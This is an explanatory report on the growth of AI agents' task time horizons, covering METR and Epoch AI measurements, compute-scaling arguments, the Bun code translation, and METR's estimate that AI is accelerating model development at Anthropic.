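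METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured something closer to everyday use. METR randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave everyone eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

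The comparison is between two models, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. It was also a pilot on a single task with an unusually clear target, since anyone can time a script. A better model may help much less when the hard part is deciding what to aim for.

### Tasks with no answer key

Kinniment and colleagues included some work of that kind in METR's November 2026 update. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models rated philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models rated the arguments less well than people did.

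Even so, models improved on the design task. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Presumably the bar marks an acceptable attempt, and an evaluation that METR would use has to be much better than that.

Two kinds of task provide little evidence, and scoring is slow because an expert has to read every answer. Small samples also can't rule out occasional success. If METR's staff had read 20 designs and found none useful, a model could still produce a useful one up to 14% of the time. METR's staff design evaluations professionally, so they may set a higher standard than other readers would. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

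*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes what its Princeton-led team calls shadow evaluations. The team found two unpublished AI papers and had their authors write down the main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars of computing and model use to answer them. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and firmly rejected both.

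The team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents' own AI reviewers had raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Wang and colleagues saw much the same thing in failed runs on far simpler questions.

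Two papers are weak evidence, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The team discloses its public scepticism about rapid self-improvement in AI, and it brought in collaborators who didn't share that view. Some of them disagreed about the diagnosis. One side saw a lack of creativity, while the other thought the agents had stuck to an early conclusion. A better scaffold might help with the second problem, for example by making the agents reconsider their plan every day.

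OpenAI's staff report a similar division of labour. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which the models then helped to implement. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said that a person had the main idea, but it only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. This is a small shift over two months, and the evidence for it is people's memory of who thought of what.

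### When the tests already exist

Agents do far better on very large jobs when someone has already defined success. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes the translation of Bun, a program he created that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, while one engineer supervised.

That is nearly 50,000 lines a day. Someone reading 1,000 lines an hour would need more than 13 working weeks to read the original, so the engineer can't have checked the translation line by line and had to rely mostly on tests. Bun's tests are largely JavaScript and TypeScript programs that run on Bun itself, so they work whichever language Bun is written in. Anyone can also run the old and new versions and compare them, which settles many questions the tests don't cover.

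A translation divides more easily than most projects of its size. The original code fixes the overall design, and an agent can often translate one file without knowing how another agent handled a distant file. Much of the job is therefore closer to METR's thousand separate mathematics problems than to a single task of many months, and a mistake in one place tends to show up as a failing test before much else depends on it. The project doesn't show that the agents have a time horizon of months or years. Sumner's team also started from an unusually good position, because Anthropic owns both Bun and Claude.

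Scientists have had similar results on a smaller scale. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects in which research groups used agents to repair or rebuild ageing programs. In one, agents rewrote STAR, a tool of more than 20,000 lines that works out where fragments of genetic material belong in a genome. The old and new versions gave matching results for more than 99.8% of 10,000 yeast fragments. Another project combined 15 quality-control tools into one program and cut the running time on a large dataset from over 15 hours to about 15 minutes.

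The agents in these projects finished well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably tell whether their work was scientifically correct, so the researchers spent less time writing code and more time checking it. Comparing a new program with an old one doesn't settle whether the results are correct, because a perfect copy of STAR would repeat any mistake STAR makes in placing a fragment. Only someone who knows the biology would think to look for such a mistake.

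## Why long-task performance rose quickly at every leading developer

Agents have improved fastest on work that a program can check, and this happened at all the large developers at about the same time. Since early 2025, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each held METR's record for the longest time horizon, and each lost it within months. An explanation has to cover both how fast performance rose and why rivals kept pace with one another.

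### How far the followers trail

The table shows which model first reached each of four horizons and when a rival's model reached the same one. The dates are release months, and METR measured both models in each row on the same version of its task suite.

| 50% horizon | First model | A rival's model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 h | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic), February 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI), November 2025 | 8 months |
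| About 1.5 h | o3 (OpenAI), April 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI), July 2025 | 3 months |
| About 2 h | GPT-5 (OpenAI), August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic), September 2025 | under 2 months |
| About 5 h | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), December 2025 | under 1 month |

The delays between American companies are shorter than the likely error in any single estimate, which can amount to five months of progress. The eight-month delay for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, is more meaningful. It fits earlier studies, reported by Fogelson and colleagues, in which developers of cheaper open-weight models often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. But METR warns that its list is incomplete, so another Chinese model may have reached the one-hour mark earlier.

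Comparing two models released in the same month also gives an estimate of how far one developer trails another. In February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex about six and a half. The gap is a little under one doubling, or roughly four months at the pace of the time. At 80% success, the horizons were 70 and 47 minutes, a gap of only two and a half months.

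Google's position is less clear. METR measured Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026, but neither set a new record. Naam estimates the 80% horizon on tasks from each company's own employees at about nine minutes for Google's agents and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI's, less than a twofold difference.

When one developer trails another by a fixed number of months, the gap in success rates is small on short tasks and larger on long ones. Suppose the leader has a 40-hour horizon and a follower is eight months behind, with horizons doubling every four months. The follower's horizon is then 10 hours. With the slope used earlier to illustrate METR's curve, the leader completes 96% of one-hour tasks and the follower 88%. On 40-hour tasks, the leader completes 50% and the follower 23%. The two models may therefore seem nearly equal to a user with small jobs but far apart to one with week-long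 projects.

### What more training compute can explain

Developers have trained each generation of models with far more computing power than the last. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that horizons have grown in proportion. In simplified form, the horizon H depends on training compute C and on how good the algorithms are, A:

H ∝ (A × C)^γ

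Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. If A therefore grows as some power of compute, C^φ, then

H ∝ C^(γ(1 + φ)).

If the horizon scales as a power of training compute, exponential growth in compute produces exponential growth in the horizon, at a proportional rate. Training compute grew by a factor of three to four a year from 2019 to 2025. In METR's original trend, the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is a factor of about 3.3 a year, so the exponent is close to 1.

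If the relation holds, horizon growth will slow when compute growth does. With an exponent of 1, compute growth of 1.5 times a year would double horizons about every 20 months instead of every seven. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projection of its own compute and found that agents would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend suggests. Their model assumes that better algorithms depend on more compute, so it excludes the possibility that AI could rapidly accelerate its own improvement through software alone.

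The step-error formula explains why steady cuts in error lengthen the horizon exponentially, but it gives a much smaller exponent for compute. If halving the error rate takes 90 times the compute, as Fogelson and colleagues estimate, the horizon grows as compute to the power of ln 2 / ln 90, or about 0.15. Increasing compute 3.3-fold each year would then lengthen horizons by only about 20% a year.

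The two exponents differ so much because they measure different things. The smaller one covers only a model's errors in predicting text. The larger one comes from comparing models released years apart, so it also includes the effects of everything else that improved while compute was growing, such as reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better scaffolds. Fogelson and colleagues also note that some of the horizons in the compute analysis are imputed from benchmark scores rather than measured.

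More compute is still a good explanation for why horizons grew, and why they grew at every company that could afford it, but it doesn't explain why they grew faster after 2024. Horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, while compute has grown 3.3 times a year. For compute to account for that, horizons would have to scale with compute to the power of about 1.9, nearly twice the exponent that fits the earlier years.

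### The break in the trend

If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks explains the rapid gains, progress should have sped up when developers began using it heavily, and mostly in subjects where a program can mark the answer.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for such a break in four measures: Epoch's general capabilities index, METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early models only. They checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the process. A curve scores well in this test only if it predicts later models, however closely it fits earlier ones.

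Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Predictions for those three were best with two separate trend lines, one for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The conclusion held both for record-setting models alone and for every main release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

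Epoch notes that the measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers had deliberately targeted and which are easy to check automatically. That fits the reinforcement-learning explanation. WeirdML complicates it, because a single straight line predicted best there even though a program marks its answers too. Epoch suggests that this is because WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers have recently trained them. Training may therefore have taught models to make good use of tools and repeated attempts, which helps agents a great deal but matters very little in WeirdML. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real break.

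Within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning, and let them use more computation per answer, so the timing alone can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of the other changes. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch could not determine the rate of growth.

### Paying for more computation per task

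A developer can also lengthen a model's horizon by spending more on each run, which lets the model reason for longer, try several approaches and keep the best. If this were the main cause of the rise, horizons would have grown much more slowly at a fixed cost per task, and growth would end when users refused to pay more.

Extra attempts bring diminishing returns. When a verifier can pick out a correct attempt, Fogelson and colleagues report that the chance of at least one success in k attempts often follows

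log(pass rate) ≈ a × k^b,

where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the task. With a at −1.2 and b at −0.3, values chosen for illustration, one attempt succeeds 30% of the time. Ten attempts raise that to 55%, a hundred to 74% and a thousand to 86%. Fogelson and colleagues also cite Ord's finding that METR's horizons show sharply diminishing returns to computation spent on a task.

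Some costs have clearly risen. Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times as large. On Vending-Bench 2, a run with GPT-6 Astra cost nearly eight times as much as one with GPT-6 Sol and earned about 8% more.

But agents have also improved at the same cost. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where METR gave every agent the same $10,000 limit, Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress and the older GPT-5 made none. When METR quadrupled the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, its preliminary time horizon barely changed. Higher spending therefore explains only part of the rise, though one contest and one token limit are too little evidence to tell how large that part is. A chart of time horizons at a fixed budget, such as $50 a task, would give a better estimate.

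### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Developers increasingly use AI to build the next model, so each model could speed up work on the one after it. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use its models for free.

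METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate was about 2, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that one could see a single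 jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace when looking only at public models.

Ord interprets the scores in much the same way. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain leaves a speed-up of about 1.4 times. METR also found a speed-up of 1.4 times when it included every developer's models. It suggested that the difference arose either because Anthropic had been behind and was catching up, or because Anthropic had tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals had.

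Anthropic's gains on the index could plausibly come from catching up, because the index covers much more than long tasks. Claude models led METR's chart in early 2025 while they were still weaker in mathematics than their general level would suggest, and that weakness has since shrunk. Closing that gap would raise Anthropic's index score quickly even if its research had not sped up. METR also acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

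### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. With a speed-up of 1.9 times, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so without its help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. If Ord's figure of 1.4 is right and AI's share is the same, the pace without AI would be about 1.1 times the old one.

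METR reached this guess partly by elimination. It was confident that growth in training compute hadn't sped up enough to account for the change. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

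Most of AI's contribution comes from assisting researchers. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, staff with access to the strongest internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight. People answered quickly, and speeding up some of their tasks doesn't make the whole company 12 times as fast.

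The amount of code that staff produce is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked what an eightfold increase would imply for research output. If output depends on code, with a weight of one third, and on other work that stays the same, such as choosing experiments, then output doubles, because 8^(1/3) = 2. If half of the new code is padding, useful code increases fourfold and output rises by a factor of only 1.6.

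That calculation is simpler than Kwa's, but it shows how the result depends on the value of each line of code. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and in every model he tried, the gain from coding agents alone was more than twofold. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. A researcher who gets twice as much done may still have to wait for the same computers to run the experiments.

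Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. The published scores support some acceleration, but readers have to rely almost entirely on METR's judgment for the 80%.

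The size of the speed-up matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at about twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when AI could plausibly be the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, but it has not if Ord's figure of 1.4 is right.

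Naam describes an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute a large part of the speed-up to faster growth in spending and other resources but don't settle what share AI contributed. The conflict with METR's account is limited, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and a developer can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Some spending also fits both accounts. For example, if Anthropic pays to run thousands of agents for its researchers, an economist can count the expense as an input while METR counts the result as help from AI.

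AI-assisted research can't have caused most of the growth in time horizons. They were already growing about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, the period METR uses as the baseline for measuring the later acceleration.

### Why rivals move together

Methods spread between developers through several channels. If each company had found its own way to lengthen its models' task horizons, the gaps between companies would probably be larger and last longer.

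Developers publish some of what they learn, so a company starting later can skip many failed experiments. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, along with the model's parameters and an account of its training. The reports on GLM-5 and KLong describe how to build thousands of checkable tasks and how to train on runs that last for hours.

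A developer can also train on a rival's outputs. KLong was trained on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and this imitation accounted for most of its gain on PaperBench. Copying takes far fewer resources than discovering the behaviour through trial and error, but it mostly helps a follower get close to the model it copies. It can't explain how the record has passed between OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, since each had to surpass what its rivals had released.

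Researchers who move between developers probably also spread unpublished methods. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and xAI recruited some of its first researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The effect is hard to measure, and there is no estimate of how many months it saves a developer.

Open scaffolds such as OpenCode give any developer a working agent loop, and in most of the controlled comparisons the developers' own scaffolds did little better than these. A better scaffold is therefore unlikely to keep one developer ahead of its rivals for long.

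Some of the similarity would arise without copying. Epoch notes that developers have explicitly targeted programming and mathematics. Public code repositories supply all of them with tasks and tests, and they try to raise their scores on the same benchmarks, such as SWE-bench. Companies that buy similar computers and train on similar tasks should improve at similar rates even if their staff never speak to one another. Because the companies share these targets, their common progress is also narrower than it looks. If a company had concentrated on tasks without a verifier, its models might have improved a great deal with little change in their time horizon as METR measures it.

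Fogelson and colleagues assume in their main calculation that all developers benefit equally from better hardware and algorithms, but acknowledge that companies can keep some of these improvements secret, which would lengthen the delays. Anthropic evidently thinks its methods are worth hiding, given its reason for redacting METR's report. But a follower can learn a lot just from knowing that something works. After o1, every developer knew that long reasoning worked, even though OpenAI had kept the training method secret.

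### The slowdown that forecasters expected

A forecast from early 2026 predicted that the fast growth in horizons would start to slow that year and return to a doubling time of seven months in 2027. Reinforcement learning had begun as a tiny part of training, so developers could expand it enormously with little extra compute. If it takes 1% of a model's training compute, using ten times as much raises the total by 9%. At 10%, the same expansion raises the total by 90%, and at 50% it raises it by 450%. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

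In November 2026, Faisal reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, almost the same as the forecast's estimate for 2024 and 2025, so there was no slowdown on that measure.

Comparing just two models suggests the same thing, but far less conclusively. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of 12 hours, and GPT-6 Astra was available by September with a horizon of about 40 hours. Doubling every seven months would have given 24 hours by then, and doubling every 3.6 months would have given 46, which is closer to Astra's horizon. But the interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide, and METR used a new suite for Astra, so two models aren't enough to distinguish the rates. A trend fitted across many models is more reliable, although one that includes the fast years of 2024 and 2025 would take some time to show a slowdown that began in mid-2026.

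OpenAI's data on its researchers' own tasks give less support for continued fast growth. The 50% horizon implied by those data doubled about every five months between March and October, but the 80% horizon hardly grew. These are rough estimates, though, and only weak evidence of a slowdown.

The main argument for the forecast still applies, because no part of training can outgrow the total budget forever. Reinforcement learning may have taken longer than expected to reach a large share, or developers may have learned to get more from each run. The forecast also included the caveat that agents could offset the slowdown if they became useful enough to speed up research. Its estimate was that if the fast growth lasted through 2027, models would have horizons of about six months by early 2028, which would probably be enough to double the pace of research at AI companies. METR estimated roughly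 that speed-up at Anthropic in October 2026, when the longest published horizon was about a week, or one twenty-fifth of six months. Anthropic's unreleased models probably had longer horizons, but they were unlikely to be 25 times as long.

If AI-assisted research is the reason growth has stayed fast, companies with the strongest internal models should widen their lead, and the lag of Chinese open-weight developers should grow beyond eight months. As of May 2026, METR's list included no Chinese model newer than Kimi K2 Thinking, so it can't show whether this has begun.
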